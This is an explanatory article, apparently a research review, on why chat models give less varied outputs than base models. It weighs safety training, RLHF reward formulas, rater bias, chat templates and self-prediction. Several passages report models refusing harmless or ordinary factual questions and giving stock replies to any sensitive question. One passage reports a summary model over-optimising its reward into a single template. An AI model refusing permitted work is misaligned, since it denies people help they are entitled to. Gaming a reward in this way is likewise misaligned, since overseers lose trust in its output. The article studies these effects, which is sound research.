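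Models don't always make the same errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Their questions were open-ended, which allows far more wrong answers than a multiple-choice test does. Still, when capable models do settle on the same wrong answer, they can't be agreeing because they know the right one. Shared training data or similar post-training is a more likely cause.

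## The case that safety training lowers entropy

Safety training lowers output entropy most visibly when a model refuses a request. When asked for help with something dangerous, a base model may continue in many different ways, while a chat model often gives one of a few stock apologies. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the diversity of model outputs, notes that the field also widely attributes the sameness of chat models in general to post-training "driven by safety objectives". The evidence on refusals is good, but the broader claim also requires an explanation of why safety training would make a model give the same answer every time to a harmless request, such as naming a tree.

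### How safety training could narrow outputs

Developers often teach refusals by pairing many different harmful requests with nearly the same reply. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, measured this repetition in three public safety datasets. They pooled the tokens from about 100,000 replies in each dataset and found that the entropy of the token frequencies was 9.18, 10.05 and 11.11 bits, compared with 12.05 bits for the same number of ordinary replies. In the most repetitive dataset, 4.8% of adjacent token pairs were distinct, compared with 20.5% in the ordinary replies.

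These figures describe the vocabulary of a whole dataset, not a model's uncertainty about one reply. But supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to match its examples, so repetitive examples should produce repetitive refusals. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports that, as we would expect, a trained model's tokens have lower entropy on average when it refuses a harmful request than when a user has tricked it into complying.

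Refusals can be varied. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes four sets of safe replies to the same harmful prompts, ordered here from least to most varied, that all teach a model not to help. The first uses one fixed sentence, and the second picks at random from ten. The third uses safe answers that the model Qwen3-8B wrote for each prompt, and the fourth has those answers rewritten in ten styles, including witty and poetic ones. A model that perfectly copied the first set would have zero entropy on harmful requests. Copying the second would give it at most 3.3 bits per reply, the entropy of an even choice among ten, and the other two sets allow far more.

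*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tests whether the content of a fixed refusal matters. Training a model to answer harmful requests with one fixed refusal had much the same effect as training it to answer them with one fixed, unrelated sentence. When each example had its own safe reply, the model's answers did not collapse to a single output. So the fixed wording caused the collapse, and the predictability explanation accounts for this equally well.

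Refusals also affect too few prompts to explain a general drop. If a model refuses 3 percent of requests with a fixed sentence and answers the rest as before, its average entropy falls by about 3 percent, assuming its responses to the refused requests previously had typical entropy. Safety training can account for a larger drop only if it also changes how the model answers harmless requests.

One way it could do so is by removing the harmful outputs that a base model sometimes produces in reply to ordinary prompts. Let m be the probability that an output is harmful. The entropy of all outputs is then

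H = h(m) + m × H(harmful) + (1 − m) × H(harmless)

H(harmful) and H(harmless) are the entropies within each group, and h(m) is the uncertainty about which group an output belongs to. Suppose 5 percent of a base model's stories are harmful and each group has an entropy of 10 bits. The total entropy is 10.29 bits, and removing every harmful story lowers it by 0.29 bits, to 10. If the harmful stories were all identical, the total would start at 9.79 bits, and removing them would raise it to 10. Deleting a small share of outputs therefore can't produce a large drop in entropy. For that, the model would also have to stop producing many harmless outputs.

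Training models to avoid contested opinions could affect a wider range of outputs, because many topics are somewhat controversial. If a base model would support a policy half the time and oppose it the other half, that choice contributes 1 bit of entropy. Safety training removes that bit if it makes the model always say that views differ. As with Christiano's "Probably", the repeated answer may also be the best one.

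Safety training may also give the model a steady character. A base model can continue a question in the voice of anyone who might have written the reply. If eight speakers were equally likely and never gave the same answer, the choice of speaker would add 3 bits of entropy. Training replaces them all with one polite, harmless assistant, which probably has a narrower range of moods and opinions than most people. But a developer who cared only about usefulness would also train the model to speak as one assistant, so safety training isn't needed to explain the move from many speakers to one.

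### Training towards a reward

Training with a reward can narrow outputs even when nobody writes a stock phrase for the model to copy. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives output y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. RLHF with the usual penalty for leaving the starting model aims to maximise

average of r(y), with y drawn from π, minus β × D(π ‖ π₀)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here in nats, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The distribution that maximises this quantity is

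π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective shows why. It equals β log Z − β D(π ‖ π*). The first term is the same whatever the trained model does, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*.

Suppose a starting model gives four outputs equal probability, so its entropy is 2 bits. One output's reward is 0.2 higher than the others', and β is 0.1. Training multiplies the favoured output's probability by exp(2), or about 7.4, before rescaling. After rescaling, that output has 71% of the probability, the others have about 10% each, and the entropy is 1.32 bits. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.05, the same small difference in reward gives the favoured output 95% of the probability and reduces the entropy to 0.38 bits.

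The same formula can also raise entropy. If four outputs start at 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent, and the reward favours one of the rarer ones by the same 0.2, a β of 0.1 changes the probabilities to about 43, 45, 6 and 6 percent. Entropy rises from 1.36 bits to 1.53. The direction of the change depends on whether the reward favours outputs that were already common.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, used the formula to explain why training often favours so few outputs. Dividing the optimal probability of one output by that of another cancels Z:

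π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π₀(y₁) / π₀(y₂) ] × exp( [r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β )

The ratio between two outputs' probabilities therefore grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. If two outputs were equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.1, a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, makes the better-scoring one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. When a reward model scores two good stories 0.1 apart, training will in effect eliminate the lower-scoring one, even if readers would hardly care which they got.

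*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives a proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because any output that starts with nonzero probability still has nonzero probability at the optimum. The proof is correct about the formula, but it does not guarantee useful variety, since an output with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

When two outputs earn the same reward, the exponential term equals one and their relative probability doesn't change. This is usually the case in training with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1 and every wrong answer earns 0. Training to the optimum therefore removes wrong answers but preserves the variety among correct ones. For example, if the starting model uses one correct method nine times as often as another, the ratio at the optimum is still nine to one, however weak the penalty.

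Training can lower entropy more than the formula predicts. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number that was either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. In all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model preferred. The formula predicts that training would preserve the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless that ratio was already extremely lopsided, training must have gone beyond the optimum or failed to reach it.

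Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues offer an explanation for this kind of loss in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025). Reinforcement learning implicitly minimises D(π ‖ π*), which penalises a model heavily for producing outputs that the target rules out but only lightly for missing some that it allows. A model that can't match the target exactly may therefore cover only part of it. GX-Chen and colleagues had already questioned whether minimising this divergence generally favours a few outputs. They argued that a flexible enough model can match the whole target, so the shape of the target matters more. Both accounts can be right, because GX-Chen and colleagues describe the optimum, while Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues describe how training falls short of it.

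Training doesn't always cause collapse, though. In a second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on open-ended chat and counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave per prompt. Two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the average from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, well within the margin of error. They also tried raising the reward for good outputs that the starting model rarely produced, so that the optimum would give all good outputs equal probability. One version of this method increased the average to 4.62 and also scored better on a separate reward model, which suggests that training for quality doesn't have to reduce variety if the reward takes variety into account.

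The formula applies only when the developer keeps the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only opposes. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to help the models learn.

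The formula includes the size of the reward, r(y), but not the reason for it. A preference of 0.2 therefore narrows the outputs in the same way whether raters gave it for safety, helpfulness or a correct answer. They might also have given it because the text sounded familiar, which would fall under the predictability explanation.

The formula even gives a reason to doubt that safety rewards cause much of the narrowing on harmless prompts. Suppose the total reward is a helpfulness score r_H plus a safety score r_S. Then

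π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp( r_H(y) / β ) × exp( r_S(y) / β )

If a user asks for a bedtime story and every likely story is equally safe, the safety score doesn't affect their relative probabilities. Only the helpfulness score narrows the range of stories, because it ranks some above others. A safety score can narrow the range only if it also distinguishes between harmless stories. Some safety scores do distinguish between harmless texts. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, reward models trained for safety give lower scores to non-standard dialects such as African American English.

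A defender of the safety explanation can object that the formula treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Training it to be cautious about weapons could also make it more cautious about kitchen knives. How far such effects spread has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the formula.

### The dispute over text-davinci-002

Much of the early discussion of mode collapse in language models goes back to *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture by a researcher known as janus. The post compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, the instruction-following model that Christiano also discussed. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always replied that there was no one answer to the question, and it often gave its chosen token a probability above 99%. The base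 model's replies varied widely.

At first, janus suspected that OpenAI might have taught the model to answer controversial questions inclusively, to avoid alienating anyone, and that the model applied the same formula to a question that only looked controversial. This is close to the safety explanation.

Other results made this explanation seem inadequate. When janus had the model continue a story about a lawyer hired by an AI system, the narrator nearly always walked out early on. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. It is hard to see how answering 97 would make a model safer, or why a rater would reward it.

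The collapse also differed from the effect of lowering the temperature. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense, because sensible alternatives had become so unlikely that the higher temperature boosted meaningless ones along with them. When janus changed a few words partway through an answer about bugs, the model usually returned to the same ending, which the post calls an attractor.

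The original title attributed the collapse to RLHF. Soon afterwards, janus learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002 and added a correction. OpenAI's documentation described the method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs rated 7 out of 7. Collapse could therefore occur in a model that was not itself trained with reinforcement learning. An OpenAI researcher said the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned their tendencies from these outputs.

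OpenAI did use RLHF for the next model, text-davinci-003, and other researchers at Conjecture repeated some of the tests on it. The strong preference for 97 did not appear. On four prompts that asked for random numbers, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than that of the two tuned models, and on another prompt it was the lowest of the three. The researchers suggested that the penalty in RLHF had kept text-davinci-003 close to its starting point, whereas supervised fine-tuning normally has no such penalty. The reward formula allows for this, since entropy can rise or fall under it.

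The result was weaker than it looked because the researchers used only a few prompts and OpenAI revealed the probabilities of only the most likely tokens. Some users also found text-davinci-003's poems even more uniform than its predecessor's, a sameness that a test of random numbers would not detect.

The episode showed that collapse can happen without RLHF, but not that RLHF is harmless. Researchers could learn even less from it about safety training, because nobody outside OpenAI could separate the safety examples from the rest of the data. One of the clearest cases of collapse in janus's post came from a model that OpenAI had trained to write summaries people would rate highly, rather than to be safe. When training went on too long, the reward for good summaries was enough to make the model write every summary to the same template, including the misspelling "postponees".

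### Llama 2 before and after post-training

Public model weights allowed a cleaner comparison. In *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B. Both versions wrote 100 continuations of "Steve is the CEO of a startup company", of up to 64 tokens each, at a temperature of 1. At each step, Mohammadi calculated the entropy of the five most likely tokens. The mean was 1.48 bits for the base model and 0.96 for the chat model, equivalent to about 2.8 and 1.9 equally likely tokens.

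Using only the five most likely tokens limits the entropy to 2.32 bits and leaves out the probability of every other token. Base models usually put more probability on those other tokens, so the full gap may be larger. A single prompt also can't show how the gap varies between tasks.

In other tests, Mohammadi found that the chat model's outputs also varied less in meaning than the base model's. Each model generated 100 fictional customers for a coffee machine that connects to a smartwatch. The base model's customers ranged in age from under 10 to nearly 70 and covered all 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. The chat model's customers were all between 28 and 35, most often 32, and covered only six types. Almost all were women, and almost all loved the coffee machine.

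In another test, the models wrote 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was", about the American computer scientist. The chat model's texts fell into four clusters and had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.16 for the base model's. Mohammadi then edited one continuation so that its second sentence began "She was not". The chat model completed that sentence and returned to one of its usual accounts, much as text-davinci-002 had done with the question about bugs. The base model's facts about Hopper were also largely correct, so better knowledge doesn't obviously explain the difference.

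Mohammadi attributes the loss of variety to RLHF, which the paper presents mainly as a way to reduce bias and toxicity. But comparing the base model with the chat model can't separate the effect of safety training from that of the rest of post-training. Meta trained the chat model on example conversations and tuned it for helpfulness and safety, and any of these steps could have lowered its entropy.

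The details don't point clearly to safety either. Training a model to be polite might explain why it wrote so few bad reviews, but so might training it to please users. No obvious safety rule would lead it to make a customer 32 rather than 45. A set of customers with almost no men and only three nationalities is also a strange result if the aim was to reduce bias. The narrowing looks more like a side effect of training than something the safety data taught directly. Measuring how much of it is due to safety training would require a chat model trained without that data.

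### Studies that vary the safety data

Few studies change the safety data while keeping the rest of post-training fixed, and those that come closest mostly measure refusals rather than the variety of outputs. Liu and colleagues trained eleven versions of Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures of safety and ordinary examples, with the safety share ranging from 0 to 100 percent. They gave the models harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "smash" an exam. The false-refusal score rose from 0.63 with no safety examples to 0.97 with only safety examples, and nearly half of that increase occurred as the safety share went from 0 to 20 percent.

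This suggests that safety data can affect answers to harmless prompts, but the size of the effect is unclear. The paper's summary says the model refused 63% of harmless questions after training with no safety examples, but its table gives the figure as 0.63%. If 63% is correct, something other than safety data must have caused most of the refusals. The test also used questions chosen because they sound dangerous, and a model that wrongly refuses many of them may still give varied answers when asked for a story.

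Anthropic's early work also suggests that safety training lowers entropy. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that, earlier in the project, many models gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question. The researchers partly solved this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. They explained that the models could learn from the harmlessness data what not to do, but not how to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request.

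The reward formula helps explain this. If the most cautious reply gets the highest safety score on every sensitive question, a model trained hard enough on that score will give the same reply to all of them. This is probably the best evidence that a safety reward can narrow answers beyond clearly harmful requests. However, it covers only sensitive questions, and the solution rebalanced the training prompts without removing the safety data.

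*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports a related problem in later models. Models trained with RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness refused ordinary factual questions more often than models trained with the paper's method. The researchers hypothesize that RLHF put too much weight on harmlessness.

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating a safety goal by training separate versions of the base model LLaMA-7B to be harmless, to be helpful and to write story outlines. For the harmless version, they prompted a model to write one harmless and one harmful reply to each conversation, trained a reward model to prefer the harmless one, and then used reinforcement learning. They did this once with replies from LLaMA-7B and once with replies from the larger LLaMA-30B.

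The published examples suggest that the two harmless models behaved differently. The model trained on LLaMA-7B's replies avoided the question and asked what the user hoped to get from the discussion, both in a confused conversation about shrimp and when asked about its least favourite religion. The model trained on LLaMA-30B's replies answered the religion question by describing the kinds of groups it liked.

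The goal and the starting model were the same in both cases, so if the difference holds beyond these few examples, it probably comes from the training replies and the rewards based on them. A few examples can't show how much variety each model lost. Comparing a harmless model with a helpful one wouldn't answer the question either, because the researchers tested them on different prompts, and conversations full of insults and illegal plans may lead to more uniform replies regardless of training.

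A better comparison would give the same harmless prompts to two models that differ only in their safety data. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes two suitable types of model that Anthropic trained with RLHF, one on helpfulness data alone and the other on both helpfulness and harmlessness data, and reports that the second type was significantly more harmless. If researchers repeatedly asked both types to name a tree, tell a joke and write a story, any extra repetition in the second type's answers would be good evidence that the harmlessness data had an effect. If the helpful-only models repeated themselves just as much, safety training could hardly be the main cause of the drop in entropy on those prompts.

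## The case that the text itself has become more predictable

The predictability explanation doesn't depend on safety data, because a model that learns to write more regular text of any kind becomes more certain of each next word. Someone who learns to end every letter with "Yours sincerely" writes more predictable letters without knowing any more about their subject. A model's output can likewise lose entropy without the model learning anything about the world or anyone forbidding the words it no longer uses.

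The regularity could come from the example answers, the raters' tastes, the fixed chat format, or the model's own earlier words. These causes can add to each other, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Narrow examples

Suppose a base model gives the hero of a story one of 50 names with equal probability, so the choice has log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits of entropy. A developer then fine-tunes the model on stories that use only four of these names, each equally often, which gives the name 2 bits of entropy in the data. Before fine-tuning, the model's log loss on the names in these stories is 5.64 bits, of which 2 bits are entropy in the data and 3.64 bits are divergence between the data and the model. Fine-tuning reduces the divergence, and a model that fits the stories perfectly has an entropy of 2 bits, the same as the data. This is the intended result of the training, and the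 model may still retain information about the other 46 names.

By the same reasoning, fine-tuning on varied data should raise the entropy of a model that is too narrow. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, prove a version of this and test it. They measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

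C(p) = Σ p(i)²

For 50 equally likely names this is 0.02, and for four it is 0.25. With q for the data and p for the model, they show that

|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √D(q ‖ p), with D in nats

The model's collision probability must therefore approach that of the data as the divergence approaches zero. This guarantee holds for any training method, but it is loose. The divergence must be at most 0.01 nats to guarantee that the two probabilities are within 0.1 of each other.

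For the main test, Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on individual people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt asked the model to answer as a member of a particular demographic group. Before this training, two answers from the same model typically matched 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers did, for three of the four models. After about 3,000 examples, the typical rate for all four was within 10% of the human rate on every survey. The researchers also trained the models on people's solutions to programming problems and measured how similar pairs of programs were in structure. Two of the models had started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and all four moved closer to the human level.

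This is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning doesn't inherently narrow a model, and that the result depends on the data. It also implies that if two models are trained on the same narrow examples, the one that fits them better should lose more variety. But the study doesn't show how narrow the training data for commercial chat models is. Olmo 3's data is likely narrow, because other language models wrote many of the examples.

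Even varied data can narrow a model's outputs if there are too few examples. Suppose stories use all 50 names equally often, but the training set contains only 20 stories. A model that copies the name frequencies in its sample can use at most 20 names, which limits its entropy to 4.3 bits. Its expected collision probability is 0.02 + 0.98/20 = 0.069, more than three times the true value of 0.02. With 1,000 stories, it falls to 0.021. One of the Qwen models in the survey experiment showed a similar pattern on one survey. Its collision rate began close to the human level, rose to 2.2 times that level early in training, and then fell back as the number of examples grew.

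### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference tuning can narrow a model's outputs even when the example answers are varied. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of mode collapse to raters' tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, which it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have documented such preferences in other settings. For instance, people come to like things more after seeing them repeatedly.

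Zhang and colleagues model the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y)

Here r_true(y) is how useful the answer really is, π₀(y) is the base model's probability for it, which stands in for familiarity, and α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimum of RLHF gives

π*(y) is proportional to π₀(y)^γ × exp( r_true(y) / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among equally useful answers, the second factor is the same, so training raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ and rescales them. Lowering the temperature to 1/γ does the same to token probabilities, but here the change applies to whole answers. Suppose the base model favors one of two equally useful methods by 9 to 1. Without the bias, training would leave that ratio unchanged. If γ is 2, the ratio becomes 81 to 1, although no rater thinks the favored method is better.

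*Verbalized Sampling* tests for this bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, using each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, and such estimates would be very unlikely if the true value were zero. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than its rival had 42 to 47% higher odds of getting the better helpfulness rating. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in about 52 to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

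The bias is real in these data but modest for any one comparison. How much it narrows a model depends on β, the penalty for leaving the starting model. It also depends on the length of the answers, because the researchers measured familiarity per token while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. If raters respond to the average familiarity per token, γ is 1 + α/(Nβ) for an answer of N tokens. With an α of 0.57 and answers of 100 tokens, a β of 0.1 gives a γ of about 1.06, which would hardly be noticeable. A β of 0.001, the value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common, gives a γ of 6.7. Four equally useful answers with base probabilities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would then end up at about 87, 13, 1 and 0 percent, and their entropy would fall from 1.85 bits to about 0.6.

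Part of the measured bias may also be a preference for quality. When two answers are equally correct, a base model may well give a higher probability to the one that is clearer or better organised. If so, some of what the formula counts as bias belongs in r_true.

Another limit is that typicality bias can only magnify preferences the base model already has, so it can't explain text-davinci-002's strong preference for the number 97, which the base model didn't share. Text-davinci-002 was not itself trained with RLHF, so the case doesn't refute the theory, but it shows that some collapses need another cause.

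### Chat formats

Developers wrap each message to a chat model in a template, a fixed set of markers that show who is speaking and where each turn begins and ends. Fine-tuning examples use the same markers, so a model may learn to associate them with the regular style of those examples.

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five instruction-tuned models the same instructions with and without the template, keeping the sampling settings fixed. The tasks included explaining everyday facts, finishing stories and recommending books. Outputs were more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one story task, removing the template doubled the average distance in meaning between two of Llama 3 8B's answers, from 0.19 to 0.38. When one model wrote 1,024 news headlines with the template, nearly all were about science. Without it, the headlines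 also covered sport, health and politics.

The experiment keeps the model's weights and the request the same, so greater knowledge can't explain the difference. The difference also appears in the model's probabilities, where entropy over the first 50 tokens of an answer was lower with the template than without it. Raising the temperature increased variety less when the template was present.

Yun and colleagues also tried replacing the template's special markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", but this recovered only some of the variety. When they kept the template and told the model to be creative, the variety of news stories and travel recommendations came close to or exceeded the level reached with the bare instruction. The variety of one set of stories barely changed, and book recommendations became less varied.

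The markers seem to narrow the output indirectly, by signaling that the model should answer in the style it learned during fine-tuning. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same examples with and without markers. If the markers were the only cause, removing them from both training and prompts should preserve variety. It did on some tasks, but on two of the three story tasks, the model trained without markers was nearly as uniform as the one that had them throughout. Presumably the bare instruction had become a signal for the fine-tuned style, because the training examples began with it.

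Some of the variety that returns without the template is the unhelpful kind that training was meant to remove. When the model trained with markers received prompts without them, its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 39% to 24% and its score for following precise instructions halved, although it did better on programming. A reward model also scored the answers given with the template higher, even when it was used to select the best of 32 attempts.

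### Text that a model can predict because it wrote it

A chat model's earlier words also make its later ones more predictable. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, collected 100 answers to each of 80 short prompts from Llama 2 models with and without RLHF. They chose a different top-p setting for each model so that short sequences of words were about equally varied. The RLHF model still repeated long passages across its answers far more often. On average, its most common ten-token sequence for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers, and a quarter of the answers shared a sequence of 25 tokens, about a sentence.

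Li and colleagues call these shared passages anchor spans. For example, when the model was asked to compare two programming languages, its answers contained several identical phrases in the same order, with different text between them. The base model's answers had no shared sequence of phrases.

They also found that RLHF models had higher log loss than their base models on web pages, scientific papers, news and even collections of chat conversations. The gap remained after both kinds of model were trained further on the type of text being tested. But the RLHF models had lower log loss on their own outputs than the base models had on theirs, and they gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9.

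Part of this result follows from the definitions, since a model's log loss on its own text is its output entropy. The high log loss on human text is more informative, because that loss would have fallen too if better prediction of text in general had caused the drop in entropy.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, separate a model's reaction to its own text from a general tendency toward low entropy on any text. They had five instruction-tuned models answer the same 20 prompts, then fed every answer to every model and recorded the entropy of each model's next-token distributions. Each model had the lowest entropy on the answers it had written itself. Because this held for all five, the result can't be explained by one model writing text that is easy for all models to predict. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B did not show this reduction in entropy on the answers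 its tuned version had written.

The advantage grew with model size, from about zero at around 2 billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats per token at around 70 billion. The paper's summary gives a larger figure, with entropy three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. This comparison is less fair than one between answers to the same questions, because it can also reflect differences in genre and format. The tuned Llama model, for instance, had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages without a template.

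In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the base model did not show the advantage. It appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only for text in the assistant's turn, and preference tuning with DPO extended it to text in other positions. Both stages train on a fixed set of texts, so a model doesn't need to train on its own outputs to acquire the advantage.

Asvin G. and Lindsey traced part of it to surprise. They took a fixed context with entropy H, added one token with surprise S, and measured the entropy H′ of the next distribution. The change roughly followed

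(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + b

A more surprising token led to a more uncertain prediction. In text a model samples itself, S equals H on average, so only b produces a steady drift. Outside the chat format, b was close to zero. At the start of a chat answer it was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity to resemble its state after a surprising token, its output entropy rose, so the link is at least partly causal. They suggest that tuning could start a cascade by making the model more confident, which leads to fewer surprises in its outputs and makes it more confident still.

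The tuned model also settled on a subject early. Given vague requests such as "Think of a food", it concentrated on fewer subjects than the base model in all eight areas tested. The researchers then supplied the first words of an answer, such as "Haggis is". The rest of the tuned model's answer had higher entropy after the vague request than after a request to describe haggis, as if the supplied words conflicted with a different plan. The base model's answer had lower entropy after the vague request, probably because the supplied words narrowed down a subject that was still undecided.

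### Whether the missing variety can be recovered

If a model has only learned to write more regularly, its parameters should still contain the alternatives it no longer uses, and a different prompt should recover some of them. The recovered answers distinguish this explanation from the others. They should be worse if entropy fell because the model learned to reject mistakes, and harmful outputs should return with them if safety training removed the alternatives. The simplest test is to change the request, though putting random text before the prompt or supplying opening words from elsewhere might also work.

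Verbalized sampling restores some variety by asking the model for several answers with a probability for each, for example "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". A model that always gives its most likely response will repeat the same joke when asked for one, but will list different jokes when asked for five. Picking one of the five at random adds log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of entropy, even if the model writes the same list every time.

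In tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method increased variety by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over a direct request. *Verbalized Sampling* also follows the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model family, through its training. With direct requests, the model's variety score fell from 22.5% in the base model to 5.3% after DPO. Asking for a list with probabilities raised it to about 15%, which the paper describes as two thirds of the base model's variety. That fraction includes the 5.3 points the model had kept after training, so the method recovered only about 56% of the variety that training had removed.

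Asking a model to state probabilities adds less than the method's name suggests. An ordinary request for a list achieved almost 90% of the gain on jokes and about 60 to 65% on poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for many answers without probabilities did about as well as asking with them, and sometimes better. The probabilities helped more when models had to name American states. They matched the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text much more closely than a plain list did, which suggests that the models still carry information about the original distribution. The researchers call this a proof of concept.

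These results fit the predictability explanation better than the alternatives. The quality of the poems stayed about the same, so the recovered answers weren't just errors, though smaller models sometimes did worse with the more complicated request. On 353 harmful prompts, six models refused 98.2% of direct requests and 97.5% of those that used the basic version of the method. Variety returned while refusals barely fell, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety training had removed variety and harmful outputs together.

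However, variety within a list is weaker evidence than variety between separate answers, because a model writing a list can avoid repeating earlier jokes, which it can't do across separate conversations. The experiment shows that the model can still produce the alternatives when asked, but not that it gives each a reasonable probability in response to an ordinary request.

Strong training can also leave a model unable to produce the alternatives even when prompted for them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where a model concentrates on one view unless told otherwise, from a loss of steerability, where it fails to adopt another view even when told to. A model could have the first problem without the second, as the simplest version of the predictability explanation would imply.

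One study trained versions of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, each reflecting one side of a cultural contrast, such as individualism versus collectivism. The training always favoured the same side. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became less able to answer from the other side, even when the prompt described it and asked for it. This ability declined with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, and it declined more when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was weaker. The decline came later when the models answered in their own words than when they chose between two options.

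The models usually also failed to identify which of the two answers matched the other view, so in most cases they weren't simply refusing to follow the instruction. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama models a little further on such matching questions, with both views represented equally. Success at recognising and at adopting the requested view rose from near zero to over 90%, while the models largely kept their trained defaults.

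The prompt alone had failed to bring back the missing view, so the prediction needs a limit. Prompting can recover a view when training has narrowed a model's habits, but may fail after long training towards one side. The quick recovery suggests that the model had kept most of what it needed to represent the other view, but the matching questions resembled the test prompts and may have taught part of the task directly. The researchers also point out that the training was far more one-sided than a commercial chat model's.

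Other losses seem harder to reverse. Li and colleagues' RLHF models remained worse at predicting human text even after further training on it. Skobelev and colleagues, however, used a few thousand examples to bring tuned models close to the variety of human survey answers. Both results can be true, because reproducing the spread of answers to a survey question is much easier than predicting arbitrary documents.

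### Whether predicting one's own text is a capability

Part of this evidence could also support the capability explanation. Li and colleagues argue that a model needs to predict its own future words to write a long, coherent answer or to pursue any goal. An author who doesn't know how a story will end can't prepare for the ending. Larger models also show a greater drop in entropy on their own text, which suggests that predicting it is a skill that improves with scale. If so, at least some of the lower entropy comes from greater capability.

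Self-prediction probably is a useful skill, but it doesn't give the model better grounds for choosing one answer over another, which is what the capability explanation requires. Planning can help a model write a coherent paragraph about haggis, yet it provides no reason to write about haggis rather than pizza. Let T be the subject of an answer and Y its text. Because the text determines the subject,

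H(Y | x) = H(T | x) + H(Y | x, T)

Suppose a model picks one of 32 dishes at random, which has 5 bits of entropy, and then writes 100 tokens with an average entropy of 1 bit each, for a total of 105 bits. If better planning reduces the average to 0.3 bits per token, the total falls to 35 bits, but the choice of dish still has 5 bits. Better planning therefore explains the fall in the total, but not why a model would choose the same dish every time.

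But the effect of planning on variety depends on when the model commits to a plan. Until a model samples its first token, its computation for a given prompt is the same on every run, so if it settles on a dish before that point, it will settle on the same dish each time. A model could instead let its first few sampled words decide the subject and plan from there, which would preserve the variety with very little loss of coherence. Early commitment of the kind that Asvin G. and Lindsey found therefore removes variety that good planning could have kept.

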